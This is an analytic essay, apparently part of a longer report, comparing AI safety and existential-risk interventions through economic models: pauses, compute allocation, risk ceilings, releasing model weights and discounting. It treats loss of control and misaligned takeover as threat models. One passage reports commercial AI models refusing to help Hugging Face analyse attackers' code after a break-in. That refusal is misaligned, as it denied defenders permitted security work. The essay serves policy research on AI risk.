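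The simplest version of his argument treats every century as equally valuable and gives each the same risk, r. If humanity gets through this century's danger, it can expect to last 1/r centuries on average, counting this one. Now suppose that a safety programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and changes nothing later. The chance that it prevents a catastrophe is f × r, so its expected value is

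(f × r) × (1 ÷ r) = f centuries

If the risk of catastrophe is the same every century, the value of a programme that cuts this century's risk by a tenth doesn't depend on how high the risk is. At 20 per cent a century, the programme has a 2 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and success gains five centuries on average. At 1 per cent, the chance is 0.1 per cent and success gains 100 centuries on average. In both cases, the expected gain is a tenth of a century. Even removing all of this century's risk would bring an expected gain of only one century.

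A programme that lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high, contrary to the usual assumption that greater danger makes safety work more valuable. Removing one point is worth a century if the risk is 1 per cent and a twentieth of a century if it is 20 per cent. Riley Harris, in a *Summary* of the paper, likewise explains that a lower level of existential risk makes efforts to reduce it more worthwhile.

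The result depends on the programme's effect ending with the century. Arvo Muñoz Morán extends the model to cover effects of different durations, changing risks and growing value. If a programme permanently cut the risk per century from 20 per cent to 18 per cent, humanity's expected future would grow by more than half a century instead of a tenth of a century. A safety technique that developers use in every later AI system might have a permanent effect, while emergency monitoring of a single system would not.

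### The time of perils

Preventing a catastrophe becomes enormously valuable if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Philosophers call the claim that risk will follow this path the time of perils hypothesis. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent, for two levels of later risk. The lower level is Ord's estimate for natural dangers alone.

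| Centuries of 20% risk, counting this one | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 82 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Risk never falls | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Making this century safer has astronomical value only if existential risk later falls soon and by a lot. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century for 20 centuries, humanity is unlikely to reach the safe period, so a single safer century gains little. If it falls only to 1 per cent, the safe period is too short to produce astronomical value. According to a summary of Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, the risk per century would have to be close to one in a million for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting until the Earth becomes less habitable. Many people who stress the importance of the far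 future put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent or more, about 100,000 times higher.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve is one reason to expect such a fall. Another is that a safe superintelligence might remove the remaining dangers, as McAleese assumes. He also mentions that settlements in space could carry on civilisation if the Earth were destroyed.

Thorstad doubts the hypothesis. According to Harris's *Summary*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for it. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's earlier model ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Rich people might consume more carefully without making dangerous knowledge less dangerous.

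Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model survives this criticism, and it does answer the objection as stated by letting technology raise the hazard directly. But the model still assumes that a rich enough society can always buy enough protection, so it shows how risk could fall but gives little evidence that it will. The superintelligence argument has a similar weakness, because superintelligence is supposed to end the dangerous period but is also one of the main dangers in it.

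The assumption that the period of high risk will end, known as the time of perils, supports both the case for speed and the high value of preventing a catastrophe. If the 1 per cent stage in the two-stage example never ended, catastrophe would be certain at any speed, and moving faster would only bring it sooner. Humanity would last 144 years on average at the present speed and 122 at double speed. Rejecting the assumption therefore weakens the case for hurrying as well as the reason to value safety work so highly. Someone who accepts it has reason to reach safety quickly and even more reason not to take a large risk on the way.

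Even a small chance that the hypothesis is true can dominate the calculation. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance that humanity will ever get the risk close to zero, which is hard to justify. In the table's example, a 1 per cent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 per cent after this century would by itself be worth two centuries, or 20 times the value under constant risk. The chance would have to be below about 1 in 2,000 to add less than the tenth of a century that Thorstad's simple model gives. A comment on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, similarly faults him for giving too little weight to uncertainty about which model is right.

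This reply depends on a very long horizon. If the analyst counts only the next ten centuries, the programme is worth 0.2 centuries if the danger ends after this century and 0.09 centuries if it never ends. Over that horizon, the time of perils makes the programme about twice as valuable, rather than 2,000 times as valuable. The rest of the difference comes from people who would live more than a thousand years from now.

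## Which AI safety measures change places when their side effects are counted?

Governments and AI companies can rarely choose how fast technology as a whole advances, so they choose between narrower measures, such as pausing one kind of research, funding more safety work or keeping an AI model private. Several of these measures rank differently when their side effects are counted, although most of the evidence comes from theoretical models whose inputs nobody has measured.

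### A model of one AI company

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, describes a leading company that divides its computing power between three uses. At full speed, 45 per cent goes to serving customers, 50 per cent to capability research to build stronger models, and 5 per cent to safety research to make those models less likely to cause harm. The company's total computing power doubles every six months.

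The model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces every later hazard. If h is the state risk of the current model and k is the transition risk for each unit of capability gained, the monthly hazard is

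(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. A month of safety research at the usual 5 per cent adds 0.086 to S, which cuts all later hazard by 8.3 per cent. At full speed, the cumulative hazard over the takeoff is 1.386, which means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

### What a month's pause is worth

During a pause in capability research, the company keeps learning about safety but stays exposed to the model it already has. The value of a month is therefore

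(knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − hazard of the current model

A one-month pause at the start of the takeoff lowers cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent. Later pauses are worth less, because the current model is more dangerous by then and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. From month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good.

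The result also depends on what the company does with the compute that a pause frees.

| During the pause | Hazard saved by a month at the start | Chance of catastrophe after a one-month pause | Pausing stops helping at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | 0.117 | 72% | Month 15.9 |
| Freed compute goes to safety research | 0.255 | 68% | Month 16.7 |
| All compute goes to customers | 0.057 | 74% | Month 14.8 |

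Moving the freed compute into safety research gives it 11 times as much compute but only 2.16 times as much learning. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, so learning continues at half speed even when customers get all the compute. The other half grows with the square root of the compute dedicated to safety research.

All these figures assume that the danger ends with the takeoff. If the final model instead stayed just as dangerous afterwards, except for the protection from continuing safety research, the same formula would give a pause at the usual safety share a positive value on every date before the takeoff ends. The cut-off at month 15.9 therefore comes from the accounting boundary as much as from the danger of waiting.

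Another omitted effect is the ordinary deaths that AI might have prevented during a pause, but they matter little at the start. About five million people die each month, or 0.06 per cent of the world's population. If losing control of AI killed everyone, a month's pause would need to cut that risk by only 0.06 percentage points to save as many lives as the delay could lose. The first month's pause cuts it by about three points. Counting these deaths would only slightly bring forward the date at which pausing stops helping.

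However, nobody has measured those three points. The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). It supposes "for the sake of example" that a full-speed takeoff lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75 per cent risk, and that good regulation could cut the risk to around 40 per cent. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to reach 40 per cent. The 0.117 is largely the 40 per cent estimate in different units, so it can't be evidence for that estimate.

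### Two years or five?

The same model estimates what customers lose. Under the strictest policy, the company spends a year with all its compute on safety research, then follows the full-speed schedule a year late. Total compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 per cent of it. Safety research gets the rest, and customers get nothing until month 30.

This policy lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. It loses all of the value of services over the first two years, but only 13 per cent over five years. The five-year loss is proportionally smaller because services grow so quickly that, at full speed, five years of them are worth 13.65 times as much as two.

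The 8 per cent and 75 per cent figures are not quite comparable. The 8 per cent figure assumes that safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as in the main scenario, while the 75 per cent figure uses the main scenario's productivity. At the main scenario's productivity, the strict policy leaves a risk of 2 per cent. The table compares the strict policy with two milder versions at that same productivity.

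| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Two-year services lost | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None | None |
| 12 months of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% of compute to safety | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |
| 12 months of learning, then the usual 5% to safety | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |

The last two policies change places. The longer learning period costs customers slightly less over two years and slightly more over five.

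The reversal is larger if services count only when people survive to use them, a condition the paper's figures leave out. If services are worth nothing after a catastrophe, full speed delivers on average only about a quarter of its nominal five-year value, and the strict policy about 85 per cent. Over two years, full speed still comes first because the strict policy delivers nothing in that time. A company that answers to customers over two years and a government planning five years ahead could therefore rank the two policies in opposite orders, even if they agreed on every fact.

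The five-year result reverses if the full-speed risk is below about 13 per cent, and published estimates fall on both sides of that figure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites forecasters who put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

### Comparing the pacing proposals

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published its proposals in August 2026. The week before, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The group suggests four options:

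- a temporary pause, with all compute serving outside customers;
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research;
- a ban on using models less than nine months old for AI research;
- a ceiling on each company's risk, such as 1 per cent a month, which independent assessors would estimate.

The group considers the risk ceiling the best option if regulators can run it well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests versions of all four options. It also tests a pause in which the freed compute goes to safety research, and a rule that moves compute from customers to safety without delaying development. The other rules each delay development by up to a year. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the 75 per cent risk, with a negative figure if the rule raises it.

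| Rule | Main scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | Safety compute also advances capability | Danger continues after the takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 58.6 | 64.3 |
| Pause, freed compute to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 48.7 | 55.5 |
| More safety research, no delay | 29.1 | 7.4 | 27.7 | 32.9 |
| Pause, all compute to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
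| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | −24.5 | −23.9 | 52.3 |
| Only older models for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 6.8 | 29.8 |

The risk ceiling changes rank the most. It slows the company late in the takeoff, when models are most dangerous, so the knowledge gained then has little risk left to reduce if the danger ends with the takeoff. The ceiling rises from fifth place to third if the danger continues, because the same knowledge reduces all the later risk. When safety research is weak, the company has to spend much longer near the ceiling, and many months of moderate hazard can add up to more risk than a few months of high hazard. These results apply to one simple way of enforcing a ceiling, and a better design might do well in more of the columns.

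The two rules that put a lot of compute into safety research early stay at the top in all four columns. But if that research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise the risk by 5.4 points, because the company would spend longer with each dangerous model.

The AI Futures Project would rather slow the later part of the takeoff, when smarter AI systems could help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, however, a 12-month pause at the very start, with the freed compute going to safety, cuts the risk to 15 per cent, and no later start does better.

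The disagreement depends on how safety research changes as models improve. If it becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then, the best time to pause is month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent for pausing at once. Either change alone moves the best date by at most about two months. Nobody has measured how well safety methods carry over to much stronger models, but in this model an early pause is only slightly riskier than a later one even if the critics of early pauses are right.

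The other main omitted effect is how rivals respond. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so a purely American slowdown could gain about a year at most. It also argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less advanced. That side effect favours a pause, but a rival overtaking during that year would count against it. Gan's model includes the rival only as a fixed 12-month limit on delay, so the table can't show which effect is larger.

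### Who gives up the compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two ways to free up compute for extra safety research, taking it from customers or from capability research. Customers lose services in either case. If the compute comes directly from them, the loss ends when the takeoff does, and nothing is delayed. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the takeoff by about three days, and customers wait longer for better models.

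Taking compute from research removes 25 per cent more hazard than taking it from customers, because the delay also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Which source removes more hazard per unit of lost services depends on what happens after the takeoff, when the company no longer needs capability research. If customers can use all the compute this frees, they lose a lot of services when the takeoff finishes late. Taking compute from research then removes 0.062 of hazard per unit of lost services, compared with 0.084 for taking it from customers. If customers can't use the freed compute, the figure for research is 0.111, and research becomes the better source. The ranking changes when customers' share of compute after the takeoff is 63.5 per cent.

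The time horizon can produce the same reversal. Suppose customers can use all the freed compute, but an analyst counts lost services only up to month 18, when a full-speed takeoff would end. By Gan's figures, research funding then removes about 0.138 of hazard per unit of lost services. This makes it look much better than customer funding, but the count omits most of the losses caused by the delay.

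The larger capability research's share of a company's compute, the less each percentage point taken from it delays that research. Above a 64 per cent share, taking compute from research has smaller side effects than taking it from customers, regardless of what customers can use later. Anthropic's registration statement implies that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on things other than paying customers, which points towards taking the compute from research. However, the 73 per cent includes free users and some safety work, so the share for capability research alone could still be below 64 per cent.

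Gan also finds that safety research can reduce the risk considerably without any delay. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of the value of their services during the takeoff and the company does most of the extra safety research early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 per cent. Spreading the research evenly over the takeoff, with the same loss to customers, lowers the risk to 58 per cent.

### Withholding a model

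A company can also try to delay other people's access to a model it has already built by withholding the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model without the developer's permission. Withholding them delays defenders as well as attackers.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies for releasing an AI model. A company can keep control of the model by running it on its own servers, give selected defenders early access before a public release, publish the weights at once with built-in safeguards, or publish them at once without safeguards. Skilled attackers can remove the safeguards, but casual ones may not bother.

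Under controlled access, attackers and defenders look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy or a similar foreign model. In the main example, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find one, and ordinary defenders about 1.43. After one year, the attackers have a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and the defenders a 50 per cent chance. Publishing the weights would therefore give defenders more new capability than it would give skilled attackers, if the model is equally useful to both. It would help casual attackers most, because they have almost no other way to get such a model.

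Controlled access always comes first if an analyst counts only the harm delayed by withholding model weights. Commey also counts the defenders' work, the other benefits of open models, casual misuse and a one-off penalty for being unable to recall published weights. With these included, giving defenders early access for about 1.7 years comes first by a small margin. The table also shows how often each policy comes first across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

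| Policy | Welfare in the main example | How often it comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders, then release | −1.07 | 31% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18% |
| Immediate release with few restrictions | −1.96 | 7% |

The ranking depends especially on how common casual misuse is and how quickly skilled attackers find substitutes. If casual misuse is very rare, safeguards are mostly a nuisance and the least restricted release is best. As misuse becomes more common, the best policy becomes release with safeguards, and then early access for defenders. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and skilled attackers are slow to find substitutes. For a given level of misuse, the case for release is stronger when attackers find substitutes faster, because withholding delays them less.

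Early access helps only if defenders put protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start works 11 per cent of the time, and an unlimited one would work about as often, one time in nine.

The percentages in the table depend on the ranges Commey chooses for his assumptions, so they should not be read as probabilities. Controlled access comes first in 8 per cent of cases when he narrows the ranges and in 32 per cent when he widens them. He also discounts later effects at 35 per cent a year throughout, which makes a permanent benefit count for less than three undiscounted years of the same benefit. A lower rate would give lasting benefits and lasting misuse more weight relative to the one-off cost of release.

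There is little evidence on the key quantities. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. That gap between models doesn't show how long a criminal group or a small hospital would take to get one working. The same month, the AI company Hugging Face tried to investigate a break-in with commercial models, but they refused to process the attackers' code. Its staff finished the work with an open-weight model on their own machines. The case shows that restrictions can hinder defenders, but not how often. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes and how much harm casual attackers would do.

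### Research, training and buying time

In 2022, some people who work on AI safety argued that about half of the field's researchers should try to delay dangerous AI instead of doing research, for example by encouraging AI companies to coordinate or persuading AI developers to take the risks more seriously. A delay gives every researcher more time, whereas one more researcher adds only their own work. If the field has 300 researchers, someone who could contribute ten years of research does as much good by delaying dangerous AI by 12 days.

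Critics answered that such efforts could easily backfire. Inexperienced campaigners might exaggerate to gain influence and drive away careful researchers. Warnings about powerful AI might attract more money to the race to build it, and if only the most careful companies slowed down, the least careful would take the lead. If a campaign has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 12 days and a 40 per cent chance of backfiring and losing 12, it gains only 2.4 days on average and no longer has an advantage over research.

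The 2026 letter shows that many people inside AI companies will now publicly support pacing, which was much less clear in 2022. It doesn't show that the campaign has delayed AI development. Measuring any delay would require an estimate of when the same systems would have arrived without the campaign.

Training programmes have a different weakness, because new researchers take time to become useful. As a rough illustration using Gan's scenario, suppose a programme trains enough people to make safety knowledge grow 10 per cent faster. If they are working when the takeoff begins, they reduce cumulative hazard by about 0.17, more than a one-month pause would. If they start a year later, they reduce it by about 0.05. The programme beats the pause only if its trainees start work by about month 6. Counting trained researchers would not show when they started work or whether any went on to work on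 capabilities.

Safety research can speed up AI development. The best-known dispute concerns learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kinds they prefer. Critics in 2022 said that the method made models more useful without making them much safer, and that it rewarded answers that only looked good to the raters. Defenders thought it was a reasonable way to teach goals that nobody can define exactly, especially if the raters looked for deception.

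In Gan's scenario, safety work that brings the whole schedule forward by a month early in the takeoff adds 0.117 to cumulative hazard. To offset this, it must remove about 8 per cent of all later hazard. This switching value is roughly the reduction that safety research achieves in an ordinary month. A technique that makes models much safer can therefore be worth some acceleration, but one that mainly makes them easier to sell probably is not.

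In more recent work, the AI Futures Project assumes, without measuring it, that spending 25 per cent of compute on safety research would advance capability as much as spending another 5 per cent directly on capability research. Its proposed minimum shares leave only 5 per cent for capability research, so this side effect would double the compute effectively advancing capability. In Gan's model, where the speed of research grows with the square root of compute, progress would be about 40 per cent faster than it would be without the side effect.

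Gan finds that whether safety research affects capability is also the most useful thing for a regulator to learn. He considers 13 versions of how safety research might work and asks how much a regulator loses by fixing the shares of compute without knowing which is true. If safety research doesn't affect capability, the loss is at most 0.15 percentage points of risk at the main level of spending. If it does, the loss can reach 5.9 points when customers can use all the freed compute, and finding out in advance would remove that loss.

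The AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could reliably tell safety research from capability research, because most projects will probably be a mixture of both. It would instead make companies publish the code and results from the compute they are required to spend on safety. A company that used this compute to advance capability would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group suggests starting at about 5 per cent of compute, which would do little harm even if all of it went to capability, and raising the share only if the published work seems to be improving safety more than capability.

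## How does discounting change the order?

Most evaluations give later effects less weight than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a benefit that arrives in one year counts for 1/1.03 as much as the same benefit today, and one that arrives in two years counts for 1/1.03² as much. Over long periods, small differences in the rate have very large effects. In an example from the Mercatus Center, an American policy research centre, saving 10,000 lives in 100 years' time is worth as much as saving 3,697 lives today at a rate of 1 per cent, 520 at 3 per cent and 12 at 7 per cent.

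### Reasons for discounting

Economists give several reasons for discounting. People may simply prefer good things sooner, which is called pure time preference. They may expect to be richer later, when an extra pound will matter less to them. A later benefit may also never arrive, because the person dies or a catastrophe ends the project. When the British Treasury set its 3.5 per cent rate in 2003, it allowed two percentage points for growing wealth, one for catastrophe and half a point for pure time preference.

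Some reasons for discounting apply only to some effects. Growing wealth is a reason to discount money but not health, because a rich person gets no less out of a healthy year than a poor one. The chance of not surviving is a reason to discount only if the analyst has not already counted it elsewhere.

Bostrom avoids counting survival twice. His launch model already contains death rates, so he uses the discount rate only for pure time preference. If the hazard rate is m and the discount rate is ρ (rho), the rest of a person's life is worth

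1 ÷ (m + ρ)

years. At his hazard of 2.5 per cent a year and no discounting, that is 40 years. An analyst who also put the 2.5 per cent into the discount rate would get 20 years. The highest risk at which launching superintelligence pays would then fall from 97 to 49 per cent, although neither the danger nor anyone's preferences had changed.

### NICE's two rates

NICE tells analysts to discount costs and health effects at 3.5 per cent a year. A committee may also consider an analysis that uses 1.5 per cent for both, but only if the treatment is for people who would otherwise die or have a very severely impaired life, is likely to restore them to full or nearly full health, and has benefits that are likely to last a very long time. The committee must also be confident that the benefits will last, and satisfied that the analysis or a commercial agreement addresses any costs the health service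 could not recover.

The lower rate can decide whether a treatment gets funded. Suppose a gene therapy costs £1 million and gives a dying child 80 years of full health. Discounted at 3.5 per cent, those years are worth 26.7 QALYs, so the therapy costs about £37,400 per QALY, which is above both values that NICE now uses. Discounting at 1.5 per cent instead raises the benefit to 46.4 QALYs and lowers the cost to about £21,500 per QALY, which is below both values.

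Companies have had little success in getting the lower rate accepted. The ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) covers 112 appraisals that finished by May 2025. Companies asked for a different discount rate in ten of them, and no committee agreed.

The ABPI, the trade association of the British drug industry, wants NICE to use 1.5 per cent as standard, which would make many of its members' medicines look like better value. The figures in its review come from the companies and cover 54 per cent of the appraisals in the period, so a committee may have accepted the lower rate in an appraisal that the review did not cover. The review is good evidence that the exception is hard to obtain, but the ABPI did not check whether the ten requests met NICE's conditions, so it can't show that committees were wrong to refuse them.

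### Should health have a lower rate than money?

Keeler and Cretin (1983), in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*, argued that costs and health should be discounted at the same rate, because otherwise postponing a programme makes it look better. Suppose a programme costs £20,000 per QALY whenever it starts, and an analyst discounts costs at 3.5 per cent and health at 1.5 per cent. Each year of delay reduces the discounted cost by more than the discounted health, so the cost per QALY falls from £20,000 if the programme starts now to about £16,500 if it starts in ten years and £7,500 if it starts in 50. There would always be a reason to wait another year. With equal rates, the figure is £20,000 whatever the starting date.

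Part of the problem comes from judging programmes by their cost per QALY. At a threshold of £25,000, waiting a year would also increase this programme's net benefit, by about 6 per cent. But a programme that costs less than about £10,900 per QALY has a higher net benefit if it starts now, because waiting loses health worth more than the money it saves.

The argument also assumes that a later programme could produce nearly as much health. That is plausible for a vaccination campaign that could start in any year, but not for an operation on a patient who will otherwise die this year. The assumption fails even more clearly for AI safety research, which cannot reduce the risk of a launch that has already happened.

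The best case for a lower discount rate for health is that people may value health more as they get richer. If the value of a QALY in pounds grows by 2 per cent a year, discounting those pounds at 3.5 per cent has almost the same effect as keeping the value fixed and discounting health at 1.5 per cent. Keeler and Cretin mention an older argument for equal rates that works only if the exchange rate between health and money stays constant. The disagreement is therefore partly a factual one about how fast the value of health is rising. An analyst who already raises the threshold each year should not also lower the health rate for the same reason.

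Dutch guidelines discount costs at a higher rate than health. From 2006 they required 4 per cent for costs and 1.5 per cent for health, and the 2024 version lowered the rate for costs to 3 per cent. The difference reduces the effect of the Dutch rule that analysts must count unrelated medical care. If such care costs €10,000 for each QALY that a survivor gains in year 20, it adds only about €7,500 per QALY to the result at the 2024 rates, because the cost is discounted more than the health gain.

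### Prevention and treatment

Prevention usually costs money years before it improves anyone's health, so a high discount rate counts against it. Suppose a health service can spend £1 million on either a treatment that would produce 45 QALYs this year or a prevention programme that would produce 100 QALYs in 30 years.

| Discount rate for health | QALYs from treatment | QALYs from prevention | Better use of the money |
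|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 100 | Prevention |
| 1.5% | 45 | 64 | Prevention |
| 3.5% | 45 | 36 | Treatment |

The order changes at a rate of about 2.7 per cent.

*Discounting surgical benefits*, by Woodward, Boyarsky and Barnett, compares two operations for an enlarged prostate, using data from a small number of patients at Washington University. The better operation depended on the patient's life expectancy and on the discount rates for costs and health, so the researchers calculated results for many rates instead of choosing one. The example supports the general point that discounting can change a ranking, but because it compares two treatments, it does not show a health service ranking prevention below treatment because of the rate.

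### Launching superintelligence at NICE's rates

The same formula shows how discounting affects the choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If m₀ is the death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, the launch is worthwhile when the risk that it kills everyone is below

1 − (m₁ + ρ) ÷ (m₀ + ρ)

The table applies this to Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400. His paper gives only one of these limits, the 97 per cent for no discounting. The last column assumes that everyone has exactly 40 years left, instead of using his constant death rate before launch.

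| Discount rate | Value of life without superintelligence | After a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk | If everyone has exactly 40 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 years | 1,400 years | 97% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 33 years | 175 years | 81% | 79% |
| 1.5% | 25 years | 64 years | 61% | 53% |
| 3% | 18 years | 33 years | 44% | 28% |
| 3.5% | 17 years | 28 years | 40% | 23% |
| 5% | 13 years | 20 years | 32% | 12% |

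A launch with a 50 per cent risk passes at NICE's lower discount rate but fails at its standard one. Superintelligence as Bostrom describes it seems to fit the conditions for the lower rate very well, since it would save people who would otherwise die and keep them healthy for centuries. But a committee would need good reason to believe the benefits would last, and nobody can give one for medicine that does not exist yet.

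The Treasury's 3.5 per cent rate is also too high for Bostrom's model. It includes allowances for catastrophe and growing wealth, which do not belong here because the model counts deaths separately and measures benefits in years of life. Removing them leaves 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, which gives a limit of about 80 per cent.

People may be much less patient than that. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of about 33 per cent a year, although the estimates varied widely. With that discount rate, Bostrom's death rates give a limit of only 7 per cent. The experimental results may also reflect participants' doubts that they would receive the promised reward, so they are a poor measure of pure time preference.

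The last column of the table shows that how the death rate changes over time also matters. Bostrom's constant rate puts too many deaths in the next few years, and discounting gives those early deaths a lot of weight. Moving those deaths later makes life without superintelligence more valuable and lowers the acceptable risk. The true limits probably lie between the two columns.

### When discounting favours speed

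If developers can wait while the system becomes safer, discounting can favour either delay or speed. In Bostrom's model, when superintelligence makes life longer but no better, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r + ρ)

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. A higher discount rate lowers p, so developers should wait longer. As with a short time horizon, the distant gains from a successful launch lose more weight than the decades that a failed one takes away.

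Suppose instead that a successful launch also makes each year of life q times as good. Waiting now has an immediate cost, because people spend another year in the worse condition, and impatient people mind that more. The formula becomes

p = (m₀ + ρ − (m₁ + ρ) ÷ q) ÷ (m₀ + r + ρ)

The table shows the best wait when the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Discount rate | Life no better | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
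|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |

The quality of life after launch affects the date a great deal with discounting but hardly at all without it, because 1,400 undiscounted years are already worth so much more than 40.

Bostrom says that discounting starts to favour speed when the improvement is "sufficiently large". His formula implies that this happens when q is greater than

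1 + (m₀ − m₁) ÷ r

Life after launch has to be only 23 per cent better if safety progress is 10 per cent a year, but about 3.4 times as good if progress is 1 per cent a year. Someone who expects superintelligence to end poverty and illness therefore has no reason to think that a higher discount rate supports caution, unless safety work is going very slowly.

At a 3 per cent discount rate and 10 per cent yearly progress, developers should delay launch if the risk is above 34 per cent, even if the improvement would be unlimited. Waiting would bring the same improvement a little later, at lower risk.

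The reversal applies only to the choice of launch date. When the choice is to launch now or never, a higher discount rate always lowers the acceptable risk. If life would be twice as good after launch, the highest acceptable risk is 99 per cent with no discounting, 80 per cent at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent and 70 per cent at 3.5 per cent. A launch with a 50 per cent risk would therefore be acceptable at both of NICE's rates.

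All these results assume that people discount by the same percentage every year. Bostrom points out that people often discount the immediate future much more steeply. Decision-makers who did the same might agree to launch in ten years, then postpone the launch each time the date arrived. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but that the danger is greater if a single developer or an international body controls the launch.

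### Does a greater danger weaken the case for safety?

Growiec and Prettner argue that the risk of extinction is itself a reason to discount. In their model, a selfish person discounts for the chance of dying, whether alone or with everyone else. A family of constant size can ignore individual deaths, because births replace the people who die, but nobody replaces the family after extinction, so its discount rate equals the yearly risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognise a greater risk of extinction become more impatient and have less incentive to prevent it, a result they call the paradox of doom.

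The first half of this argument is sound. If the chance of extinction is a constant 1 per cent a year, a railway whose benefits arrive in 50 years loses 39 per cent of its expected value. At 0.1 per cent a year, it loses only 5 per cent.

But safety work, unlike a railway, is meant to change the risk of extinction. The next table shows the value of reducing that risk permanently if people also discount at 1 per cent a year for pure time preference. A future with a yearly extinction risk M is then worth 1 ÷ (M + 0.01) years.

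| Yearly extinction risk | Value of the future | Gain from halving the risk | Gain from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 years | 4 years | 9 years |
| 1% | 50 years | 17 years | 50 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 8 years | 91 years |

Removing the risk entirely is worth more when the risk is higher, contrary to the paradox. The value of halving the risk rises until the risk reaches about 1.4 per cent a year and then falls, because the remaining half still leaves people with a short future. The paradox therefore partly holds when safety work can remove only part of the risk, much as in Thorstad's argument about persistent risk.

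Growiec and Prettner accept that their conclusion fails if people believe an intervention will lower the risk. They call this the "only exception", but it includes any safety programme that its supporters expect to work. They also offer no evidence that people who learn about extinction risks become less patient.

### Extinction now or later

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a planner should accept for faster economic growth. Transformative AI, in their model, could do every economically valuable task better than people. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year and there is no risk of extinction. If it is built, it takes over the main decisions and growth might reach 30 per cent a year, but a misaligned system would kill everyone.

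As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The middle columns of the table show the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction. The last column shows how far away extinction must be for the planner to accept it even if it is certain.

| Discount rate | Acceptable risk, γ = 1 | Acceptable risk, γ = 1.5 | Earliest acceptable extinction, γ = 1.5 |
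|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 613 years |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 118 years |

(For a 3 per cent discount rate and γ of 1.5, the paper's text gives the acceptable risk as 0.0028 per cent, but its own results show 0.28 per cent.)

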